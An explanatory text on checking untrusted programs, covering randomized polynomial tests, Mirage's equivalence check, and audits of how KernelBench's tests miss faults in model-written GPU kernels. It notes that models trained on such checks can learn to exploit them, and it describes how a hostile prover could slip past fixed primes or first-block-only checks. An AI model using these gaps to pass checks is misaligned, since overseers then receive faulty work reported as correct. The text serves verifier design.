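In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, Blum and Wasserman (1996) propose building checkers and correctors into hardware and software. They specify some for multiplication and division on any processor, meant to correct errors that arise for any reason during the chip's lifetime, which would include damage after the manufacturer has tested it. In *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, Wasserman and Blum also consider systems that use real numbers and have to respond quickly. They suggest that a checker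 save time by generating and storing random bits in advance. If the program is untrusted, the verifier has to prevent it from accessing the stored bits.

### Polynomials that differ agree at few points

Linear functions are the simplest polynomials, and random checks also work for polynomials of higher degree. The degree of a term is the number of variables multiplied together in it, so x²y has degree 3, and the degree of a polynomial is that of its highest term. The calculations take place in a finite field F, such as the remainders after division by a prime, where there is no rounding and division by anything except 0 is possible. Let |F| be the number of elements. The Schwartz–Zippel bound states that if two different polynomials of degree at most d are evaluated at a random point, then

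Pr[they agree] ≤ d / |F|.

For one variable, this holds because the difference is a polynomial of degree at most d, which can be zero at no more than d points.

Suppose a program should compute (x + y)² but computes x² + y². The difference is 2xy. In arithmetic modulo 101, this is zero only if x or y is 0, so the check misses the error for 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs, or 1.97%. The bound gives 2/101, or 1.98%. In a field with 2^61 − 1 elements, the chance of missing the error falls to less than one in 10^18.

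The degree d has to be small compared with the field size |F|. The polynomials x^101 and x differ, but they leave the same remainder after division by 101 for every whole number x. Here d / |F| is 1, so the bound does not rule out agreement on every input. Degrees can grow quickly in programs. For example, squaring a number 60 times in a row gives a polynomial of degree 2^60.

This method can also check a task that doesn't look algebraic. A sorting program's output has to be a rearrangement of its input. For an input a1, …, an and an output b1, …, bn, the verifier draws a random z from the field and compares

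(z − a1)(z − a2)…(z − an) with (z − b1)(z − b2)…(z − bn).

If the output is a rearrangement of the input, the products are equal for every z. Otherwise, they are different polynomials of degree n. For the input [2, 1, 2] and the wrong output [1, 1, 2], the products are equal only at z = 1 and z = 2. With a million numbers, all smaller than 2^61 − 1, a wrong output passes with probability below 10^-12. The verifier also checks that the output is in order, which completes its check of this output.

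The Schwartz–Zippel bound applies only if the program computes a polynomial of low degree. An untrusted program might compute one everywhere except at a single point, and a random test would probably miss that point. The verifier can read the program and confirm that it contains only additions and multiplications, which is much easier than understanding why the program is correct. Alternatively, it can treat the program as a black box and correct its outputs.

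To correct a program for a polynomial of degree 2, the user draws a random r and runs the program on x + r, x + 2r and x + 3r. The right answers always satisfy

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

For example, let f(x) = x², with x = 20, r = 5 and all results reduced to remainders after division by 101. The program returns 19 for input 25, 92 for 30 and 13 for 35. The formula gives 3 × 19 − 3 × 92 + 13 = −206, which leaves remainder 97. This is correct, because 20² = 400 also leaves remainder 97. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 runs, so if each run is wrong with probability at most ε, a round is right with probability at least 1 − (d + 1)ε. The program therefore has to be more reliable for higher-degree polynomials before correction helps.

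### Tensor programs with division and exponentials

Neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), and much of their work consists of tensor programs, which add, multiply and transform large arrays of numbers. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that searches for faster versions of such programs. For example, a network may divide a row of numbers x by a number s and then multiply by a matrix W. Since (x/s)W = (xW)/s, the GPU can multiply first and divide afterwards, which lets it combine steps that would otherwise need separate passes through memory. On six parts of common networks, Mirage's versions ran 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as the best existing ones.

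The search proposes many candidates. To discard those that aren't equivalent to the original program, Mirage runs each candidate and the original on the same random inputs in a finite field. If the programs only added and multiplied, the Schwartz–Zippel bound would limit the chance that a wrong candidate passes. Division is not much harder, because two fractions are equal exactly when cross-multiplying gives equal polynomials. But networks also use exponentials such as e^x, and a finite field has no number e.

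Wu and colleagues replace e with a random number ω whose powers repeat. They choose primes p and q such that q divides p − 1, and draw ω from the numbers whose q-th power leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For example, if p = 7 and q = 3, ω can be 2, whose powers leave remainders 2, 4, 1, 2, 4, 1 and so on. The rule ω^x × ω^y = ω^(x + y) still holds, and ω^x depends only on the remainder when x is divided by q.

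The test therefore keeps two remainders for every number, one after division by p for use outside exponents and one after division by q for use inside them. Exponentiation uses the remainder for q and produces only a remainder for p. Its result can't go into another exponent, so the theorem allows at most one exponentiation on any path from an input to an output. It also allows division and any operation linear in each of its inputs, such as matrix multiplication.

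In the theorem, the difference between the two programs has the form

(f1/g1) × e^(h1/u1) + (f2/g2) × e^(h2/u2) + … + (fk/gk) × e^(hk/uk),

where every f, g, h and u is a polynomial in the inputs. The number k counts the terms, each a fraction times an exponential, after combining any that have the same exponent. If the programs are not equivalent, they pass one random test with probability at most about 1 − 1/k. The theorem also requires q to be greater than d × k^4, where d bounds the degree of the polynomials.

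By the same calculation as for the zero-failure bound, on the order of

k × ln(1/δ)

tests are enough to bring the chance that a wrong candidate passes them all below δ. Here 1/k takes the place of ε, but no smaller failure rate can escape, because the theorem shows that every wrong candidate fails at least about that often. With k = 10 and δ = 10^-6, about 140 tests support a claim about every input. With k = 1,000, the number rises to about 14,000, and q has to exceed a trillion.

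Suppose a candidate computes e^(x + y) where the original computes e^x + e^y. The difference has three terms with different exponents, so k = 3, and under the theorem the candidate could pass up to about two thirds of tests. With p = 227 and q = 113, it passes only 0.4% of them. The bound covers the worst case, and ordinary mistakes may be much easier to catch.

Mirage's implementation relies on this. It uses the primes 227 and 113, because small primes make the tests fast on a GPU. It runs only one test but compares every element of the output. With q = 113, the theorem's condition fails for any k above 3, since 4^4 is 256. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong candidates could pass the test, but report that they haven't observed any. They plan to add a check with the full guarantee for the best candidate at the end of the search.

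That is reasonable for a search with no adversary, but an untrusted prover could exploit the fixed primes. A program that adds 227 × 113 × x to the right answer leaves the right remainder for both primes, so it would pass any number of tests. To prevent this, the verifier should draw large primes at random after the prover submits the program. If the prover submits M candidates, the verifier should also replace δ with δ/M, as with any choice among many programs.

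### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about formulas in exact arithmetic, and several kinds of fault can enter between a formula and the code that runs.

One limitation is that a test in a finite field can't detect errors from floating-point arithmetic. GPUs store numbers with limited precision, so two formulas that are equal in exact arithmetic, such as e^x / e^y and e^(x − y), can give different results. In half precision, the 16-bit format that Wu and colleagues used to measure speed, the largest number is 65,504, and e^12 is about 162,755. With x = y = 12, the first formula divides one overflowed value by another and returns no valid number, while the second returns 1. Mirage also needs two implementations of each operation, one in modular arithmetic for the test and one in floating point for use, so testing the first won't reveal a bug in the second.

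Data races are another difference between a GPU program and a formula. A GPU runs thousands of threads at the same time, and a thread that reads a value before another thread has written it will get the wrong number. Whether this happens can change from run to run. It can't happen in a formula, because every operation always has its inputs.

After the check, Mirage also chooses how to arrange each array in memory, orders the operations, inserts the points at which threads wait for each other, assigns memory addresses and generates the final code. Wu and colleagues say that their memory and scheduling choices don't affect correctness, which is true if the code that makes them has no bugs. If that code put two arrays in overlapping memory by mistake, the program would compute wrong results even though its formula had been verified. The verifier therefore still has to run the finished program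 on ordinary floating-point inputs and compare the outputs within a tolerance, which gives only a bound on a failure rate.

The theorem doesn't cover some operations, such as ReLU, a common step in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with 0. In a finite field, no number is negative in a useful sense, since −27 and 200, for example, leave the same remainder when divided by 227. For programs with such operations, Wu and colleagues have a separate verifier that uses an automated theorem prover, but somebody has to state the mathematical properties of each new operation by hand.

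### How much code has this structure

Probably only a small share of everyday code has enough structure for self-correction. Good candidates include arithmetic with large numbers, cryptography, matrix calculations, signal processing and error-correcting codes. Most programs read text, look up records, apply business rules and format the results. A payroll program that handles one employee correctly may have a special case for the next, with no equation relating the two results.

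Even a program with a useful equation may not qualify. Splitting a range in two shouldn't change the range parser's combined result, so a user could try to correct the parser by splitting each range at a random point. This would work if the parser were wrong only on "417-902". But if it is wrong on all 583 ranges that start at 417, about 0.1% of its valid inputs, then every split of "417-902" has a first part that the parser gets wrong. The method fails because the parts, unlike r and x + r for a linear function, aren't spread uniformly over all inputs.

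Result checkers work for more programs, since they only require that the output be easier to check than to compute. Sorting, factoring and solving equations all qualify. For a route planner, checking that a route uses real roads is easy, but checking that no shorter route exists generally isn't.

The verifier also has to know something about the correct program in advance. For a matrix product, it needs only the definition of multiplication. For a linear function, it needs the equation that linear functions satisfy and the value at 1, and for a polynomial, it needs the degree and a way to recognize the right polynomial. Mirage needs the original program as a reference and a list of permitted operations. If the prover suggests the equation, the verifier has to check it like any other property the prover wrote. For most code people request from a model, nobody knows such an equation, so the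 verifier can establish only a failure rate under a stated input distribution.

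## Measuring what the chosen inputs miss: model-written GPU kernels

A bound on a failure rate applies only to the inputs the verifier draws, so the verifier also needs to know which faults those inputs would miss. Researchers have measured this for GPU kernels, functions that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor, for example to multiply two matrices. Neural networks spend much of their running time in kernels, so people ask language models to write faster ones. Mirage considers only candidates built from operations it can analyze, but a language model can write arbitrary code. The usual check therefore compares the kernel with a reference program on a few random inputs.

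### How KernelBench judges a kernel

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole neural networks. Each task has a reference program written with PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and a generator for random inputs of a fixed size. A language model writes a replacement for the reference program, and the checker runs both programs on five random inputs. If the outputs match, the checker compares the programs' speed.

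Two correct kernels rarely give identical outputs, because the processor rounds after each addition and the kernels may add the numbers in different orders. In single precision, the 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding 1 + 1 first gives 16,777,218. To allow for such differences, the check accepts an output if every element satisfies

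|output − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|.

If the reference gives 100, for example, anything from 98.99 to 101.01 passes.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker* that public rankings of models use these verdicts, and that developers also use them as the reward when training models to write kernels. A model trained this way can learn to exploit whatever the check misses.

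### A hundred inputs against five

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether five inputs are enough by running 100 generated kernels on five inputs and then on 100. In both tests, the same 50 kernels passed on every input and the same 19 gave wrong values on every input. The other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others, so they chose five as a good compromise between catching errors and saving time.

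The experiment shows that few kernels pass the five-input test by luck. A kernel that failed on 10% of inputs would pass five of them 59% of the time, but would almost never pass 100. All 50 kernels that passed on five inputs also passed on 100. By the rule of three, at most about 6% of the kernels that pass five inputs would fail on 100.

But both tests used the same generator and tolerance. If the generator never triggers a kernel's fault, or the tolerance always hides it, the kernel will pass with 100 inputs just as it does with five. The experiment showed that a longer test would give the same verdicts, but not that those verdicts are right.

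### Faults that more draws cannot reveal

Du and colleagues report that KernelBench's inputs lie between 0 and 1. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with 0, so a kernel that leaves it out gives the same outputs on these inputs. The kernel's failure rate under this distribution is therefore zero, and drawing more inputs from it would not reveal the error. An example task in Ouyang and colleagues' paper uses a normal distribution, which includes negative numbers, so the gap may not affect every version of every task. Zhu and colleagues note that drawing only negative numbers would be no better, because every right answer would then be 0 and a kernel that ignored its input and returned 0 would pass.

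Softmax is another example. It turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 by dividing each e^x by the sum of all of them. Good implementations first subtract the largest number in the list from every element, which leaves the answer unchanged but stops e^x from overflowing. In single precision, e^x overflows from about x = 89, so the test, with inputs below 1, can't detect a kernel that skips the subtraction.

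Even when the inputs trigger a fault, the tolerance can hide it. One KernelBench task applies softmax to 393,216 numbers, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10^-6. The check accepts any error up to 0.01, about 4,000 times that average, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes every time. With a list of 64 numbers, the average output is about 0.016 and the check would reject all zeros, but Du and colleagues found that it would still accept an error of 39%.

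The verifier can fix this by scaling the tolerance to the size of the outputs. Comparing logarithms also helps, since the natural logarithm of 2.5 × 10^-6 is about −13, and zero has no finite logarithm.

### Scoring the test with planted faults

Mutation analysis can measure how much a test misses. Du and colleagues applied it to the first two levels of KernelBench in five steps.

1. They had a model write a correct kernel for each of 188 problems, because much of the code behind PyTorch's operations is not public and so can't be altered. An automated check compared each kernel with the reference.
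2. They applied 124 fixed rules, each of which makes one small change. A rule might replace a plus with a minus, skip the last step of a loop or remove a barrier, which is a point where threads wait for each other. This produced 10,303 faulty versions, or mutants.
3. They discarded 1,594 mutants that didn't compile and 456 that duplicated another mutant or the original.
4. For each of the remaining 8,253, they searched for a witness, meaning an input on which the mutant fails and the correct kernel passes. They found one for 7,384.
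5. They ran KernelBench's five inputs on those 7,384 and counted how many mutants failed.

The search for witnesses keeps undetectable mutants from lowering every test's score. Some of these mutants behave exactly like the original, while others have a real fault that comparing outputs can't reveal, such as writing past the end of an array into unused memory.

KernelBench's check caught 6,136 of the mutants and missed 1,248, or 16.9%. If all 869 mutants without a witness were also detectable, the share missed would be 25.7%. The results varied widely by type of fault, in a breakdown that covers 7,362 of the mutants.

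| Type of fault | Mutants | Missed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | a plus becomes a minus |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | the kernel swaps rows and columns |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | a tie goes to the last maximum instead of the first |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | the kernel skips the end of an array |
| Synchronization | 400 | 27.8% | the kernel lacks a barrier |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | the kernel stores results in 16 bits |

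Arithmetic faults usually change most of the output, so almost any input reveals them. Boundary faults often affect code that runs only when the input doesn't divide evenly into blocks, but KernelBench's input sizes usually divide evenly. A missing barrier matters only if one thread overtakes another, which rarely happens on small, regular workloads.

Most of the missed precision faults come from one rule that rounds results to half precision. The check misses 169 of the 183 mutants this rule produces. Such rounding changes a number by at most about 0.05%, so the result normally stays within the tolerance unless it overflows. Some users would accept such a kernel. Without this rule, the check misses half of the remaining precision faults and 15.0% of all faults.

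The overall figure also depends on how many mutants of each type the rules produce. Arithmetic faults make up nearly half of the mutants. If the six types counted equally, the check would miss about 28%. The breakdown by type is therefore more useful than the total to a verifier who knows which mistakes to expect.

### Stricter checks and the correct kernels they reject

Other researchers had already proposed stricter checks, and the mutants provide a way to compare them. KernelBench-Verified, published in 2026, multiplies the original inputs by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1 and lowers the tolerance to 0.001. According to Du and colleagues, KernelBench-Verified found that the reported speedup of model-written kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88 under these rules, so the kernels were slower than PyTorch.

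On a larger set of 8,215 mutants that included whole networks, this version caught 8.5 percentage points more than the original. The new inputs contributed 4.0 points and the tighter tolerance 4.5. Multiplying by −1 can expose a missing ReLU, but none of the four changes alters an input's dimensions, so the test still never runs the code that handles leftover elements.

Du and colleagues also tested a fuzzing recipe by Sarkar that draws numbers of very different magnitudes. They rebuilt it from its description because the code isn't public. Their version caught 86.2% of the mutants but rejected correct kernels 107 times.

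The false rejections come from large numbers that cancel. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. A correct kernel may use either order, but the difference is far larger than the tolerance for a result of 1. When Du and colleagues scaled 4,096 numbers of mixed sign by 300, a correct kernel failed the check for this reason. Large numbers that all have the same sign are much safer, because the sum and its tolerance grow along with the rounding error.

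As with invalid inputs in programming contests, some of the apparent gain in detection comes from rejecting programs whether or not they are correct. A verifier can guard against this by running the reference in both single and double precision and discarding any input on which the two results differ by more than the tolerance. On two of KernelBench's whole networks, the reference fails this comparison even on the official inputs, with an error as high as 0.74 on one of them, so the check can't give a meaningful result for any single-precision kernel on those tasks.

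### Two well-chosen inputs

Once the researchers knew which inputs caught which mutants, they chose a small set to catch as many mutants as possible. They repeatedly added the input that caught the most mutants the set still missed.

| Inputs per problem | All mutants caught | Held-out mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
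| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

The results in the second column are partly guaranteed, because the count includes only mutants that at least one input in the collection catches. The last column is a fairer test, because Du and colleagues chose the inputs using half of each problem's mutants and scored them on the other half. But both halves come from the same rules, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of fault.

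A typical pair has one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness, such as an array whose last element is much larger than the rest. The random input is useful because 90 mutants failed only on ordinary random inputs. If an array is mostly zeros, for example, a kernel that reads the wrong position will usually read another zero, which hides the error.

They also compared several ways of generating new inputs, using 1,154 mutants that KernelBench's inputs had missed. Random fuzzing caught 21.6% of them, and a language model told only that tests may miss subtle bugs caught 42.9%. A model given the list of fault types and the safe range of magnitudes caught 61.0%, and one that saw actual mutated code caught 57.3%. The last two results aren't directly comparable, because the model with the list had more attempts per problem. But the list was useful, and a verifier can supply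 it without knowing what is wrong with a particular kernel.

If the prover is untrusted, the verifier should keep only the pattern of the two chosen inputs, such as a large last element, and draw the numbers after the kernel arrives.

### What a mutation score leaves open

A score of 98% means that the inputs detected 98% of a particular set of planted faults, and the share of wrong kernels they would detect could be different. Du and colleagues use their scores to compare tests and to show that a test misses certain faults, but they say that the scores can't certify a kernel.

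Each mutant also differs from a simple, correct kernel by one small change. Fast kernels often use specialized hardware and complicated memory transfers that the simple kernels don't use, and they may contain several faults that interact. As a check, Du and colleagues had a model write 60 optimized kernels. Of the three that were wrong, one didn't compile and the other two had faults that fit the types in the table. Two examples are too few to tell how well the planted faults represent real ones.

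Like other averages over known faults, the score doesn't limit what a hostile prover can get past the test, since the prover can choose a fault that none of the rules would produce.

### How many accepted kernels are wrong

Two groups have re-examined kernels that earlier checks had accepted. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points, because it varied the numbers in an input but not its size or memory layout. The kernels they examined all came from one system, the AI CUDA Engineer by Lange and colleagues.

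In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) audited 2,638 kernels from another public collection. The collection doesn't record whether a kernel was correct, so they counted a kernel as accepted if it had a recorded speedup. They applied ten tests, including extreme numbers, other input sizes, repeated runs, lower precision, and inputs containing infinities or NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation such as 0/0). The share of kernels that fail depends heavily on the test.

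| What counts as a failure | Share of the 2,638 kernels |
|---|---|
| KernelBench's standard check rejects the kernel | 6.3% |
| KernelBench's check rejects it with a tolerance of 0.0001 | 15.4% |
| It fails a test that needs no tolerance, leaving out the test with NaN and infinities | 8.7% |
| It fails a test that needs no tolerance, including that one | 39.5% |
| It fails any of the ten tests | 62.1% |

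Most of the 39.5% comes from kernels that replace a NaN or an infinity with an ordinary number. For example, if a kernel computes ReLU as "x if x is greater than 0, otherwise 0", the comparison is false when x is NaN, so the kernel returns 0 where PyTorch returns NaN. Shah and Shrestha count this as an error because the kernel is supposed to replace the PyTorch code exactly, and because a NaN is often a sign that training has gone wrong. They acknowledge that the kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs. The 39.5% figure is relevant to users who rely on NaNs to detect problems in training, but the figure is closer to 8.7% for users whose data and intermediate results never contain NaN or infinities.

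The 8.7% includes kernels that give different results on repeated runs, fail to run, or reuse the memory that holds an earlier output. One matrix multiplication appeared to run 4.04 times as fast as PyTorch because it returned its result in the same memory on every call, overwriting the previous result. This fault may not appear if the user copies each result before the next call, but it is a fault at any numerical tolerance.

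Shah and Shrestha's tests rejected 1,487 kernels that KernelBench's standard check accepted, and accepted only 14 that it rejected. They examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 to be broken outright, 8 to be wrong only under a stricter tolerance, and 7 to be outside the audit's scope. They drew this sample before excluding some unsuitable kernels, so the final set should contain fewer out-of-scope cases. Even so, the 1,487 probably include many kernels that some users would accept.

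They also tested 213 kernels that the system examined by Zhu and colleagues had recorded as correct. All of them failed when the tests included half precision, which the kernels were not designed to support. Without those tests, 43 failed (20.2%), 37 of them on a different input size. This supports Zhu and colleagues' finding that tests with fixed sizes miss many failures, although the two groups selected kernels differently. Zhu and colleagues also reported the drop in the overall share of correct kernels, whereas the 20.2% is the share of accepted kernels that failed.

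A kernel that fails on another input size may not be wrong, because each KernelBench task specifies the exact size the kernel has to handle, and engineers often write a separate kernel for each size. The verifier should therefore state which sizes, number formats and special values a kernel must support before testing it. Otherwise, groups that define correctness differently can disagree about whether the same kernel is correct.

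### Comparing formulas with Volta

Data races depend on timing, not input, so a kernel can pass thousands of tests and still contain one. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, a tool that tries to prove that two kernels compute the same mathematical function for every input and every order of threads. Volta analyzes the low-level code that the compiler produces, so it can also catch errors introduced after somebody chose the right formula. It works in four steps.

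1. Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers, taking one thread at a time up to the next barrier.
2. It records which memory each thread reads and writes between barriers. If one thread writes to a location that another reads or writes, Volta reports a race.
3. If there is no race, each output is now a formula in the inputs. A theorem guarantees that any other order of threads would give the same formula.
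4. Volta rewrites both kernels' formulas in a standard form and checks that they are equal.

For a softmax of two numbers, one kernel might produce the formula e^x / (e^x + e^y) and another e^(x − M) / (e^(x − M) + e^(y − M)), where M is the larger of x and y. Multiplying the top and bottom of the second by e^M gives the first, so the two formulas are equal for all x and y.

Volta took about 46 seconds to prove that a model-written convolution kernel matched its reference, and less than a minute each to do so for three matrix-multiplication kernels from Anthropic's Claude Code. It also checked optimized kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial on adding numbers quickly, proving three correct and finding races in three others. The three with races relied on a kind of automatic coordination between threads that NVIDIA later withdrew.

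The tool handles only kernels whose input sizes and memory addresses are known in advance, and it doesn't support square roots. To save time, it compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way. An untrusted prover could write a kernel that is right only in the first block, so the verifier would have to check every block. Driscoll and colleagues say this could take too much computation for very large models.

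Volta's proof, like Mirage's theorem, is about exact arithmetic. Volta ignores the effect of converting to half precision, so it would accept the fault that KernelBench's inputs missed in 169 of 183 cases. It also proves that softmax with and without the subtraction are equal, although only the version with the subtraction works on large numbers. A successful proof therefore doesn't replace running the kernel, especially on very large numbers.

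### Combining tests and proofs with RESOLVE

Many fast kernels use hardware features that proof tools can't yet handle, so *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) proves facts about simpler versions. Its system first runs the kernel repeatedly on the same input, delaying some memory operations to see whether the output changes. A coding agent then rewrites the kernel and the reference with as little parallel work as possible. The system accepts each rewrite only if its outputs match the original's bit for bit on every test. Finally, agents translate the two simpler programs into a proof language, test the translations in the same way, and prove that they compute the same formula over the real numbers.

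Bitwise comparison needs no tolerance because each program is compared only with a version meant to round exactly as it does. The proof then deals with the rounding differences between the kernel and the reference. The agents write the specification from the reference alone, so the untrusted kernel can't influence it.

Vedadi Gargary and colleagues tried this on 100 kernels that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for KernelBench's single operations. All had passed the benchmark's tests. Fifteen matched the reference bit for bit, and two were empty kernels. The empty kernels were for ELU and hardtanh, which both return numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged. If the test inputs came from that range, a program that returned its input would pass, which may explain why these two did.

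They took 14 of the other kernels through the whole process and proved 11. Two of the remaining three used operations that the proof language lacked. The third replaced an exponential with an approximate formula, which may be accurate enough in practice but isn't equal to the exponential. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a kernel is wrong.

The test for races also misses some faults. The researchers planted synchronization faults in 143 kernels, and the test detected 92. Of the 51 it missed, 3 were in code that never ran and 28 never changed the final output. The other 20 involved threads within a single group of 32, whose relative timing the system can't alter.

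The links between each original program and its simpler versions also rest on tests. A kernel that is wrong on one rare input could match its simpler version on every test, and the proof would then apply to a program without the fault. When the prover is untrusted, the proof still covers every input, but only the sampled tests support the claim that it applies to the submitted kernel. Volta avoids this weakness for the kernels it can handle because it analyzes the submitted kernel's compiled code.

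Testing a kernel for changing outputs took a median of about 88 seconds. For the 14 kernels that went through the whole process, the median total was 143 minutes, and the agents read and wrote several million tokens for each one. It makes sense to start with tests, since they quickly reject many bad kernels. A proof becomes worthwhile when the kernel will run at large scale, when a wrong result would do serious harm, or when the prover may have hidden a fault that random inputs are unlikely to reach.
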